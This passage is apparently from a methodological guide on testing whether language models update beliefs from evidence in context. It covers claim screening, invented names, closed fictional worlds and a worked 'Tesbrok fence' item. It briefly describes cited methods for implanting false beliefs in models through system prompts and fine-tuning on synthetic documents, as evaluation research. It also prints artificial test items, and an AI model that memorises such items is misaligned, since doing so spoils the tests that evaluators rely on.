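This gives 30 percent in the first example and 50 percent in the second. The correction assumes that the model's tendency to answer no is equally strong for both wordings, which may not hold for a famous myth. People often debunk a myth with a negative sentence, such as "the Great Wall is not visible from space", so the negation may be more familiar to the model than the claim. A large gap between the two answers is a reason to look further, even when the corrected figure is close to 50 percent.

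#### Repeated questions

A model can recall a fact in one answer and miss it in the next. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times* describes how Mesut Cicek and his team asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 research hypotheses true or false, ten times each, to test its consistency. ChatGPT was right 76.5 percent of the time in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025, and had particular trouble recognizing false hypotheses.

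If a model brings up the refutation in a fraction q of its answers, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a refutation appears in 10 percent of the model's answers, the tester has a 65 percent chance of seeing it at least once in ten answers and a 95 percent chance in 29. The tester needs to allow some randomness in the model's output, or the repeated answers will be nearly identical and add little information.

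### Asking what the model knows about the things in the claim

The model may have learned a fact that refutes the claim but that no paraphrase of the claim brings up. Suppose the claim is that a certain engineer designed a certain bridge. A model that has learned nothing about the engineer might give every version of that sentence a 50 percent probability, yet name the real designer when asked who designed the bridge. The tester should therefore ask open questions about each person, place, object and date in the claim, as well as questions that the true version of the claim would answer. It helps to ask these before mentioning the claim, since the claim can influence the answers.

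Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a two-stage version of this check in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They tested whether a briefing on common persuasion tactics would help GPT-4o-mini judge claims it had no specific knowledge of. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so they started from 20 events or topics with developments after that date.

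In the first stage, the researchers asked the model when each event happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and which specific facts it could recall. For 12 of the 20 events, the model reported reliable knowledge from before the cutoff, so they excluded those. Many of these topics recur, so the model had information about earlier developments even if it had none about the latest ones.

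In the second stage, they took 800 AI-generated false claims about the remaining eight events. For each claim, the model gave a verdict and chose one of four descriptions of its basis:

| Basis the model reported | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Specific facts from training | 1 |

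The model reported specific facts for only one claim in 800, but reported that it could judge almost half of the claims from general knowledge. For example, it can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people without having read about a particular meeting. The model lacked a reliable basis for judging only 17 percent of the false claims about the 2024 forum, compared with 55 to 63 percent for four events including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. Conspiracy theories about the forum are much older than the model's cutoff.

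These labels depend on the model's own reports, and Guo and colleagues did not inspect the training data. There is some evidence that the labels are informative, because GPT-4o-mini was much worse at telling true claims from false ones where it reported no knowledge. On a 1-to-7 believability scale, it rated true claims 1.27 points above the false claims for which it reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above those for which it reported no basis.

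But self-reports can also miss knowledge. One of the eight events that passed the first stage was Project 2025, a conservative plan for restructuring the US government. GPT-4o-mini reported no reliable knowledge of it and could give no specific facts, although the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, started the project in 2022, well before the model's cutoff. The model may have known little about it, or the question may not have elicited what it knew. The question also covered the restructuring itself, so the model might have taken it to be about later events.

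A model can also invent facts about a name it has never seen. These answers matter even though the model can't have learned them, because invented facts still give it a starting belief. If that belief bears on the claim, the claim is a poor choice for that model.

### Searching the web and the training data

The checks so far depend on the model's answers, so the tester should also search the web for the claim. The search should cover the exact wording, each name on its own, pairs of names, and the true version of the claim. Searching only for the false version will miss pages that state the correct fact without mentioning the mistake.

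Nutter and colleagues searched for every name they had made up, such as Caldrin Opley and the Treaty of Vellmoor, and found no matching person, company or object. This search is easy, and it catches a common problem where a name that sounds made up already belongs to a small company or a character in a novel.

An invented claim can also become known to models. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease called bixonimania. In early 2024, the team published two blog posts and two research reports about it online, and chatbots later described it as real. A model tested on bixonimania now may already have learned about the disease, the hoax, or both. The tester should therefore repeat the search shortly before each round of testing.

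Search engines cover only part of what a model may have been trained on. Training data can also include books, pages that no longer exist and text in other languages. Searching the training data itself would be better, but most companies do not publish it, as Koopman and Zuccon point out. Downloading a model's weights does not give access to the data. Fully open models, such as the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI, do have public training data.

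Even in the full training data, an exact search misses paraphrases. A search for "designed the bridge" won't find a document that says "the bridge was the work of" someone else. Searching for the names close together, in any order, misses less but returns more irrelevant results. If a search of the full training data finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the model never saw the names. It is weaker evidence that the model can't judge the claim, because general knowledge may be enough.

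### Comparing dates with the knowledge cutoff

If the events in a claim happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, its training data can't include reports of them. This is a useful check for claims about recent news, but people may write about an event before it happens. The Paris Olympics were in summer 2024, but Paris won the right to host them in 2017, so the training data for a model with an October 2023 cutoff could include a great deal about the plans. Elections, court cases and product launches have the same problem.

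The relevant date is therefore the earliest date on which someone could have written a text that settles the claim. This is usually the day of the race for a false claim about who won it, but may be years earlier for a false claim about where it took place.

Cutoffs differ between models, so a claim that suits one model may not suit another. Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose January 2025 cutoff came after the 2024 events they had chosen. They relied on the model's reports instead of the cutoff, and these indicated that it had no basis for 105 of the 240 false claims in their main sample, almost the same number as for GPT-4o-mini. That is plausible, since the claims were generated for the study and had never circulated. But a model trained on information about the event has more information it can use to refute an invented detail, and its report may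 not reflect this.

A published cutoff is also only a guide. Developers may train a model further on newer text, and a chatbot with web access can look up later events. To check whether the model was trained on later material, the tester can switch off search and ask about a few well-documented events from the months after the stated date. If the model gets them right, the tester should use a later cutoff date.

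### Choosing a rejection threshold

The tester needs to decide in advance which answers rule out a claim. Otherwise, a tester who has spent an hour writing a claim can easily excuse a suspicious answer.

Nutter and colleagues averaged each name's probability of being real over their seven phrasings and several system prompts. They kept a real name only if the average was above 0.5 and a fictional or made-up name only if it was below 0.5. All 156 candidates passed on Qwen3-14B. Five failed on Llama-3.3-70B: four made-up names and one fictional name with an average of about 0.5. The final set had 50 real, 49 fictional and 47 made-up names, plus the five names from the training documents.

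This threshold suited a study of whether further training blurred a distinction the model could already make, but it would be a bad one for a test of updating. Qwen3-14B gave the made-up names an average probability of only about 6 percent of being real. The claim "Orrenhaus Labs is a real company" is therefore new to the model, but its probability starts almost as low as that of a famous myth, so contrary evidence can't lower it much further.

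A test of updating needs claims that the model starts out unsure about, for example with 30 to 70 percent confidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 should then lower a Bayesian's confidence by at least 20 percentage points. The smallest drop is at the bottom of the range, from 30 to about 10 percent. Claims that relate invented things to each other, such as that one invented town is larger than another, fall in this range more easily than claims that the things exist.

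A probability inside the band is not sufficient, because a model may be unsure while holding relevant facts. A reasonable rule is to reject a claim if any of the following is true:

- the corrected average probability is outside 30 to 70 percent;
- any single paraphrase gives an answer below 15 or above 85 percent on most repetitions;
- any answer to an open question contains a fact that bears on the claim;
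- the web or the training data contains the claim, its refutation or the invented names;
- a text that settles the claim could have existed before the cutoff.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment, but a tester can check them by running the screen on claims whose status is already known. Famous myths should fail, and so should obscure true facts that the model can recall when asked directly. If those facts pass, the questions are too weak. If nearly all freshly invented claims fail, either the rule is too strict or the claims are too implausible.

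Strict screening makes sense here. If a good invented claim is rejected unnecessarily, writing another takes a few minutes, but a claim the model already knows can produce a convincing curve that reflects prior knowledge rather than updating in context.

A screening result applies only to the model version tested. In experiments by Nutter and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B directly on synthetic documents raised its average belief in unrelated made-up names, which did not appear in the documents, from about 6 percent to about 60 percent. So training on other material can change a model's starting beliefs about a claim.

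Obscure real-world mistakes need special care because a model may have learned the mistake but not the correction. Researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted scientific articles was true, and it gave a positive answer about two thirds of the time, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. At least some of these claims would pass a check for known refutations, but they would still be unsuitable. The model's high starting confidence may come from the original article, in which case evidence against the claim would compete with something the model had learned.

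### Screening three claims

The following example applies the checks to a myth, an obscure historical error and an invented claim. The model's answers are hypothetical, but they show how the checks can disagree.

- **The myth:** "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon."
- **The historical error:** "Henry Norman's 1895 book was the first to suggest that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon."
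- **The invented claim:** "The pumping station at Orvesk Tarn moved more water in its third week than in its second."

The historical error is false because William Stukeley suggested the same thing in a letter in 1754. The invented claim is false according to a logbook the tester wrote for the test.

| Check | Myth | Historical error | Invented claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, five paraphrases | 1, 2, 2, 1, 3% | 55, 60, 45, 50, 58% | 50, 52, 48, 55, 47% |
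| Negation, average | 98% | 48% | 49% |
| Corrected probability | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| Open questions, ten answers | All ten explain the myth | Three mention Stukeley's letter | None has relevant facts |
| Web search | Many refutations | Stukeley's letter and its date | No match for the name |
| Earliest text that settles it | Long before the cutoff | Long before the cutoff | This week's logbook |
| Decision | Reject | Reject | Keep |

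The myth fails every check. The tester could have stopped after the first paraphrase.

The historical error is more dangerous because the model's answers to the direct questions suggest that it has no idea whether the claim is true. They are all close to 50 percent, and its answer to the negated claim is consistent with them. The model mentions Stukeley only when asked the open question of who first suggested that the wall could be seen from the Moon, and then in just three answers out of ten, so a tester who asked once would probably have missed him. In the test itself, a passage about eighteenth-century English antiquaries might remind the model of the letter. Its confidence in the claim would then fall sharply, even if the passage contained no evidence about who wrote first.

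For the invented claim, suppose the tester asks "What do you know about Orvesk Tarn?" ten times. The model answers nine times that it doesn't recognize the name, and once describes a small mountain lake in the north of England. That description is a guess from the word "tarn", which means a mountain lake, and doesn't help the model decide which week had more pumping. The tester can keep the claim, although a name without a familiar word would be safer.

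A small change could make the invented claim unsuitable for the test. If the claim were that the station moves more water each week than the Amazon, the model would reject it at once. The name would still be new and the web search would still find nothing, but the claim would contradict what the model learned in training about the Amazon's size.

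## Writing false statements the model cannot have seen

The claim about the pumping station at Orvesk Tarn passed every check, but the station doesn't exist, so it isn't obvious what would make the claim false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", in which both names are made up, and classes them as neither true nor false. It is sensible for a model to believe neither that sentence nor its negation. To make such a statement false, a tester has to supply facts that contradict it.

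### Where the truth value comes from

The claim about Orvesk Tarn is false if the tester's logbook has a lower figure for the third week than for the second. Other tests use a rule, or a rule applied to a record, to determine whether a claim is false.

The tester also has to decide which way the record goes, and should leave this to chance. People who make up falsehoods by hand tend to leave traces in the wording, such as an odd detail or an extra negation. As the classifier of Namjoo and colleagues showed on TruthfulQA, even crude traces can separate right answers from wrong ones. The remedy is to write the claim first and then toss a coin to decide whether the record will make it true or false. Because the toss doesn't depend on the wording,

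P(true | wording) = P(true) = 1/2

and no feature of the sentence can predict the answer. A tester can check this by training a simple classifier on the wording of some claims and trying it on 200 others. It should be right about half the time, and luck alone will usually keep it between 43 and 57 percent.

The coin flip also makes about half of the claims true. If all of them were false, a model that treated every claim as false would score very well.

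*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) applies a similar idea to real facts. It takes 37 relations from a large database, such as a person's birthplace, and writes one sentence template for each. It then pairs each subject with its true object and with a false one taken from another subject. The two resulting sentences differ only in the object, and a database lookup shows which is true, so no language model has to write or label anything. The same method works if the tester fills the database with invented facts.

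### Four kinds of novel statement

Novel false statements differ mainly in the prior they leave.

#### Altered real facts

The oldest approach is to take a real document and change a fact in it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) called this entity substitution in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions with passages that answer them and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked which country the United States fought in the First World War, a model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan". If it answers "Germany", it is relying on memory.

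There were four kinds of replacement: another name for the same thing, a different answer of the same type, an entity with a chosen level of popularity on Wikipedia, and an answer of the wrong type. Human graders judged 84 to 98 percent of the first three kinds fluent, but only 16 percent of the wrong-type answers, such as one that named the United Nations as the guardian of the gates of heaven.

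To measure reliance on memory, Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They divided the number of times the model gave the original answer by the number of times it gave either the original or the substitute answer. This ratio rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. A model they trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time.

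Those models are now very old, and current ones follow a wrong passage much more readily, as in the experiment by Jeripity Venkata. But a model that follows the passage may still retain the memorized answer, and a change of instruction could bring it back.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar split. They put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and asked questions that depended on them. The model acted on the false fact in 30 percent of its responses, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in only 8 percent.

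Their collection of 10,280 false facts also shows how much the strength of the prior can vary among altered facts. Some contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that light travels slower than sound in air. Others would mislead anyone but a specialist, such as the claim that Newton's *Principia* stated the second law as F = ma. The model's prior against the second kind is weaker, but the tester doesn't know how weak, and a passage about Newton could still lead the model to recall the correct history.

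#### Events after the knowledge cutoff

Sutradhar and Roger also wrote facts dated after the model's cutoff. Some of these still conflict with the model's priors, although they describe them as leaving no prior to overcome. For example, in one of them the physics laboratory CERN announces in March 2026 that it has found a "chrono force", which acts only on particles moving faster than 90% of the speed of light. The model's training data can't include news from that month, but the physics it does include makes the announcement very unlikely. The model would have a much weaker prior against a claim about which of two evenly matched teams won a game.

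*LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses news questions to find a model's knowledge cutoff, excludes questions about scheduled events and questions answerable from general knowledge. Even so, one model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, either because it could guess the answers or because the grading was wrong.

A model can also have more than one cutoff. On the benchmark, Mixtral-8x22B's knowledge dropped at three separate dates, so an event just after the first might still be in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date instead of its stated cutoff. The weights can't contain anything later than the release unless the developer changes them, but an updated system prompt can still add recent news.

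Some models don't give a usable prior for recent events. In *LLMLagBench*, refusal rates on questions about later events ranged from 13 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 99 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claims about recent events may also stop being novel when the next version of the model is trained on newer data.

#### Invented things in the real world

A made-up company or city avoids the problem of dates, but the model may doubt that it exists, as Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B did with the names Nutter and colleagues made up.

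This doubt lowers the prior of every claim about the thing:

p(claim) = p(thing exists) × p(claim, if it exists)

Suppose a model gives Orrenhaus Labs a 6 percent chance of existing. If the company is equally likely to be in Oslo or Bergen, the claim that it is in Oslo starts with a probability of 3 percent.

The screening procedure's correction for yes-or-no bias can hide this. Suppose the model also gives 3 percent to the negation, because it takes "Orrenhaus Labs is not in Oslo" to imply that the company exists. The corrected probability is then 50 percent and the claim looks ideal, even though the two original probabilities add up to only 6 percent. The tester should therefore also check that the probabilities of the claim and its negation add up to roughly 100 percent.

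The probability a model assigns to an invented thing being real depends on the thing's name. Nutter and colleagues planned to train models to believe in a separate set of invented names. Before that training, Qwen3-14B gave these names a 25 percent chance of being real on average, and Llama-3.3-70B gave them 39 percent. Before measuring the prior, a tester can raise it further by showing the model a passage that establishes that the thing exists.

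#### Closed worlds

In a closed world, the tester states everything that matters, including the prior. If the rules specify that exactly one of two fences is tall and that a coin toss decided which, each fence has a 50 percent prior probability of being the tall one. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the BeliefTrack benchmark this way in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, so that a program could compute the correct belief after every turn.

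Closed worlds can be large. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) took 161,000 connected facts from the database Wikidata, renamed everything in them and generated thousands of documents from the result. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Related names had to change together, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A parallel set of documents kept the real names, and the difference between a model's scores on the two sets measures how much prior knowledge helps the model.

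In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made fictional versions of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, including the Apollo program, and drew the new numbers from ranges around the real ones. A model could still recognize a well-known story from its structure, even with new names and numbers, so it is safer to test updating with a fictional world written from scratch.

| Kind | Example | Prior before the evidence | Main difficulty |
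|---|---|---|---|
| Altered real fact | The US declared war on Taiwan in 1917 | Strongly against the claim | The model can recall the real fact |
| Event after the cutoff | A certain team won last week's match | Weak if the event was hard to predict | A later model may know the result |
| Invented thing in the real world | Orrenhaus Labs is in Oslo | Low if the model doubts the thing exists | Doubt about existence looks like doubt about the claim |
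| Closed world | The first of two fences is the tall one | Whatever the rules imply | The tester has to write every rule |

The Orvesk Tarn claim is on the border between the last two kinds. It becomes a closed-world claim once the tester adds a rule for how the weekly amounts came about.

### How unfamiliar statements affect other beliefs

A passage full of invented names may change a model's answers even when it contains no evidence about the claim. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 21 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its framework, Perturbation Stability of Truth (P-StaT), treats a batch of statements that are neither true nor false as though they were true, and counts how many true statements the model then stops accepting.

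The statements covered where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some were fictional but probably familiar to the models, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is about a city in a cartoon. Others were synthetic, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

The synthetic names had to look like real names without matching any. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* describes a generator that splits real words into overlapping groups of letters. Split into pairs, "ability" becomes ab, bi, il, li, it and ty. The generator then counts how often each group follows another and builds new words with the same frequencies. If "or" follows "no" six times in the list and "ov" follows it four times, the generator will follow "no" with "or" 60 percent of the time. It used pairs for country names and groups of three letters for most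 other names.

Dies and colleagues then used databases, a language model and web searches to filter out names that already existed. They made one synthetic set that imitated the spelling of the real words and another that imitated the fictional ones, so that spelling alone couldn't explain a difference between familiar and unfamiliar statements.

The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they checked familiarity indirectly, by measuring how well each model predicted the names in a sentence. For cities, Llama-3.3-70B gave the tokens in the correct name an average probability of 25 percent in true statements, 18 percent in fictional ones and 2 percent in synthetic ones.

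In the main experiment, each model judged a set of true statements with nothing else in the prompt, then judged them again after 100 fictional or synthetic statements. It could answer true, false, or neither. A model retracted a true statement if it called the statement true the first time but not the second. The table gives the median share of statements retracted, out of the true statements that each model called true the first time.

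| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, spelled like real words | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, spelled like fictional words | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar statements was less clear for drugs. Prompts with only 20 or 50 statements gave much the same ordering. A comparison with prompts that contained true statements did too, which suggests the effect was not just due to more text in the prompt.

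It is less certain that the models lost half of their beliefs about cities, because "neither true nor false" counted as a retraction. That answer reasonably describes the 100 sentences the models had just read, so some models may have repeated it for the next sentence without becoming less sure where Surat is.

In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize true statements from the models' internal activations, then retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements labeled as true. Retraction rates stayed below 8 percent, and for cities the fictional statements caused more retractions than the synthetic ones. But this experiment gave the models no new information, so it is not evidence about updating in context.

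The first experiment gives testers a good reason to use the same invented names equally often in the evidence for a false proposition and in the irrelevant comparison text. They can also ask about a few well-known truths at the end of each run. If the model's confidence in those has fallen too, the passages have affected the model through something other than the evidence they contain.

### Building an item

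The first step is to choose a relation, such as "is in" or "is taller than". It should allow only one right answer, because otherwise a changed answer may also be true. For example, a person can have several employers but only one birthplace.

Relations with sharp boundaries also work better than vague ones. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) paired each statement a model believed with many others it did not reject, and estimated how often the model kept the belief. The median model kept its beliefs about city locations in 88 percent of the pairings, compared with 71 percent for drug treatments and 74 percent for word definitions.

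The next step is choosing names, which should be pronounceable and suit the type of thing they name. Tighidet and colleagues also kept related words consistent, such as a place's name and the word for its inhabitants. Each name then goes through the screening procedure, including the open questions and the web search.

The tester then writes two versions of the claim, one true and one false, that differ only in a name. The tester changes the name instead of adding "not" because negation is one of the surface features that can reveal the answer. A coin toss decides which version the records make true.

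Each claim needs a supporting passage, a contrary passage and an irrelevant one. The three should match in length, layout and, as far as possible, wording. If the contrary passage is twice as long as the supporting one, a difference in the model's response could come from the length.

Plain records, such as a logbook from an openly invented setting, are probably better than imitation news stories because they don't have to pass as real. *Believe It or Not* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rate how artificial 40 generated documents looked, and Llama rated most kinds as highly artificial. Some scored nearly as high as documents that opened with a warning that they were synthetic. Rewriting the documents barely changed Llama's ratings, and Claude 4 Sonnet rated the rewritten versions as more artificial.

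Finally, people should read the items. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft their questions and answers, then had 15 people check them. Almost half of the drafts needed changes, and the work took about 200 hours for 100 documents. The researchers also wrote rules for the replacement numbers so that parts still added up to their totals, events stayed in order and lifespans stayed realistic.

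For a test of updating, readers first guess which of the twin statements is true, before seeing any evidence. With 20 readers, anything from 6 to 14 votes for one twin is compatible with an even split, and a more lopsided vote suggests that the wording favors one of them. Readers then sort the passages into supporting, contrary and irrelevant. Any passage they disagree about needs rewriting.

### A worked item: the Tesbrok fence

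Suppose a tester wants to replace the Great Wall myth with a novel claim and first tries "The Tesbrok Wall is visible from space". A web search finds no such wall, so the claim is new because the name is, but a model may still give it a probability of only 4 percent.

The rest of the sentence is a problem because it repeats the wording of the Great Wall myth. The model has also learned that most walls are far too narrow to see from orbit. A passage about the width of the Tesbrok Wall could therefore trigger the usual refutation, just as a passage about the Great Wall could.

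A simple check is to ask about the claim with the name removed. If the model also gives "A certain wall is visible from space" about 4 percent, its low prior comes from the form of the claim.

Random assignment by coin toss does not fix this. It ensures that the wording can't predict the answer in the tester's records, but the model's starting belief comes from its training, where the wording did predict the answer. Changing "space" to "orbit" or "wall" to "fence" probably won't help much either, because the myth is still recognizable.

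The tester therefore drops the wall, space and the word "visible", and keeps only the underlying idea that whether someone can see a thing depends on its size and distance. The model reads these rules at the start:

> The Tesbrok fence and the Ulmarek fence are each 4 kilometers from North Station. The builders tossed a fair coin to choose which fence to make 2.7 meters high, and made the other 2.1 meters high. A fence meets the sighting rule at a station if its height in centimeters is at least 60 times its distance from that station in kilometers. The survey gauge shows the correct height in 80 percent of readings and the other fence's height in the rest. Its errors are independent.

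At 4 kilometers, the rule requires a height of 240 centimeters, so the taller fence meets it and the shorter one doesn't. The twins are "The Tesbrok fence meets the sighting rule at North Station" and the same sentence about the Ulmarek fence, so exactly one is true. Suppose the coin makes the Ulmarek fence taller, so the Tesbrok claim is false.

The invented term "meets the sighting rule" avoids confusion with the ordinary meaning of "visible". From 4 kilometers away, the fences appear about 1.8 and 2.3 arcminutes high, which is above the limit of the average eye, so both might well count as visible in ordinary English. A model that used its knowledge of eyesight would then disagree with the records, and the tester could mistake this for a failure to use the evidence.

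The contrary passage has 42 words:

> On the morning of the ninth, crew B set up the gauge beside the Tesbrok fence. The sky was clear and the ground was dry. The gauge gave a height of 2.1 meters, and the crew wrote that figure in the log.

The supporting passage has 2.7 in place of 2.1. The irrelevant passage keeps 2.1 but has "equipment shed" in place of "Tesbrok fence". All three passages therefore have the same length and nearly the same words. The tester could also give the shed an invented name, to match "Tesbrok".

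If the Tesbrok fence meets the rule, the gauge shows 2.1 meters in 20 percent of readings. If it doesn't, the gauge shows 2.1 meters in 80 percent. The contrary passage therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, like the astronaut's report in the earlier example, except that here the figure follows from the rules. The correct answers are:

| What the model has read | Tesbrok claim | Ulmarek claim |
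|---|---|---|
| The rules only | 50% | 50% |
| One contrary passage | 20% | 80% |
| Two contrary passages from separate readings | 6% | 94% |
| One supporting passage | 80% | 20% |
| The irrelevant passage | 50% | 50% |

A model that only becomes more doubtful as it reads will lower its confidence in both claims, while one that uses the evidence will lower its confidence in one and raise it in the other, keeping the total at 100 percent. Neither model can rely on a memorized correction, because nobody has written one.

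The tester should draw the gauge readings at random, using the stated 80 percent reliability. If the tester keeps only the readings that count against the claim, the gauge no longer has that reliability, and the percentages in the table no longer apply.

### Leaks that remain

#### The sound of a name

An invented name can still carry information. "Norminsk" ends like Minsk and Chelyabinsk, so a model would probably rate it as more likely to be in Russia than in Peru. Dies and colleagues avoided this clue by putting their invented cities in invented countries. One of the made-up names that Nutter and colleagues used, "tavoxidine", sounds like a drug, so a model would initially assign a much higher probability to the claim that it treats headaches than to the claim that it is a river.

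In the fence item, one name might sound taller or sturdier than the other. To cancel out any such effect, the tester can swap the two names in half of the runs and average the results. If the answers change a lot after the swap, it is better to replace the names.

#### What is usual for the category

A model can doubt that a bridge is 5 kilometers long without recognizing the bridge. If only one bridge in fifty is that long, the correct prior for any unknown bridge is 2 percent, so the claim's probability starts too low to fall much further, as it does for a famous myth. Many of the false claims that Guo and colleagues used had a similar weakness.

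Comparing two invented things of the same kind mostly avoids this problem, because general knowledge about bridges, for example, gives no reason to expect one invented bridge to be longer than another. The alternative is to state the base rate in the rules, such as that half of the bridges in this region are longer than 5 kilometers, though a model may not fully believe a rate far from the real one.

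#### Publishing the test

A novel statement stops being novel when later models train on it. Gu and colleagues cite MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions that models should not be able to answer without the accompanying text. Llama-3.3-70B, released in late 2024, scores over 26 percent without it.

They automate the whole process so that anyone can generate a fresh world with new names. A tester can do the same on a small scale by publishing the generator and its rules but keeping the current items private until testing is over. New items can also be too similar to old ones. Sutradhar and Roger handled a similar problem by rejecting any evaluation fact whose wording was too close to that of a fact in their training set.

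Random assignment gives some protection even if the items leak. If the test writers toss the coins again for each new edition, a memorized answer will be right only half the time. Memorization will also be easy to spot, because a model shown only the rules should give the Tesbrok claim a probability of 50 percent. If it gives 90 percent, it has probably seen an earlier edition.

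## Running the test and measuring the update

In the Tesbrok fence example, the rules imply that a model should assign the claim a probability of 50 percent before it sees any gauge readings and 20 percent after one contrary reading. Suppose a model answers 50 percent and then 35 percent. Its answer moved in the right direction, but the reading may not have caused the whole drop, and the part it did cause may be too small. To check both, the tester needs comparison runs and a way to convert the answers into an evidence weight.

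### The protocol

In each run, the model reads the rules, then one passage or none, then a question about the claim. The tester runs every combination of claim type and passage type, which is called a factorial design. The table shows what two hypothetical models would answer if the supporting and contrary passages had likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4.

| Claim | Model | No passage | Supporting | Contrary | Irrelevant |
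|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Uses the evidence | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Novel | Relies on memory | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Known myth | Uses the evidence | 2% | 8% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Known myth | Relies on memory | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

After the contrary passage, the two models differ by 30 percentage points on the novel claim but only 1.5 on the myth. The gap on the myth is slightly larger after the supporting passage, but it is hard to interpret because a sensible reader would doubt a passage defending a famous myth.

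Myths are still worth including for comparison. Suppose an opening prompt persuades a model to accept both myths and novel false claims, and the model is then given equally strong passages against each. If its confidence falls much more for the myths, much of that drop is probably due to the model recalling from training that they are false.

The irrelevant passage has the same length and layout as the other two, so it shows how far the model's answer moves when the text contains no evidence. A modest test with 20 novel claims, 20 myths, four kinds of text, five paraphrases and five repeats of each takes 4,000 calls to the model.

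#### Separate calls

The tester should ask for the prior and the posterior in separate new conversations, each containing the full rules. Answers from separate conversations often contradict each other, and Filbry and colleagues think answers within one conversation are more consistent because the model can see what it said before. But a model that sees its earlier answer of 50 percent may choose the next number to fit it. Averaging can't remove that influence, though it does cancel out random differences between separate conversations.

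*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses this kind of procedure. Its prompt contains the evidence and the event but no actions or payoffs, so a possible reward can't affect the stated belief. The procedure runs the prompt five times per case, each time in a new context, and averages the answers.

#### Paraphrases and orders

Each claim should appear in several wordings, with the same wordings in every condition. If the prior and posterior come from different wordings, the difference between them mixes the effect of the evidence with that of the wording.

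When a run has more than one passage, the tester should also vary their order. One supporting and one contrary reading of the same gauge cancel out, so the right answer is 50 percent in either order. If a model answers 44 percent when the contrary reading comes last and 56 percent when the supporting reading comes last, it is giving extra weight to the later reading. A tester who always put the contrary reading last would mistake this for extra sensitivity to contrary evidence.

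#### Decisions to make before the first run

Before the main runs, the tester should write down which answers to discard, how to combine the rest and which comparisons to make. Otherwise, choosing what to exclude can produce the result. Suppose a model's answers vary randomly around 50 percent. If the tester discards every claim on which confidence didn't fall, assuming the model must have misunderstood it, the remaining claims will show a convincing fall.

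Before the main runs, Jhang fixed the hypotheses, the rules for missing answers and the smallest effect that would count as meaningful, and tested the procedure on 30 separate items. In that trial, the program that extracted the probabilities rejected some usable answers, for instance because a model had written an extra probability in a heading. Jhang rewrote the extraction rule after looking at the formatting errors but not at the probabilities. For one small model, OLMo-2, the new rule accepted 98.9 percent of first attempts in the main runs, whereas the old one would have accepted only 58 percent.

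A few answers will still be missing. Jhang also recalculated the affected results with the missing values set to whatever was least favorable to the conclusion. If the conclusion still holds, the missing answers can't have caused it.

### Three ways to read a belief

#### Stated probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the probabilities a model states reflect something that also guides its other answers. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet.

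Researchers used a model's probability answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used that belief to predict the model's decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting probability answers from decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, while weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in the highly capable models.

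Even so, a model's stated probabilities may contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) collected GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 14 forecasting questions for each of 100 stock-day pairs. It then looked for sets of bets against those probabilities that would profit whatever happened, which can exist only if the probabilities are inconsistent. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 percent of the amount staked, while rounding could account for at most 0.005 percent. This inconsistency is small in money terms, but a tester can easily check for larger ones by adding up the model's answers to the two fence claims.

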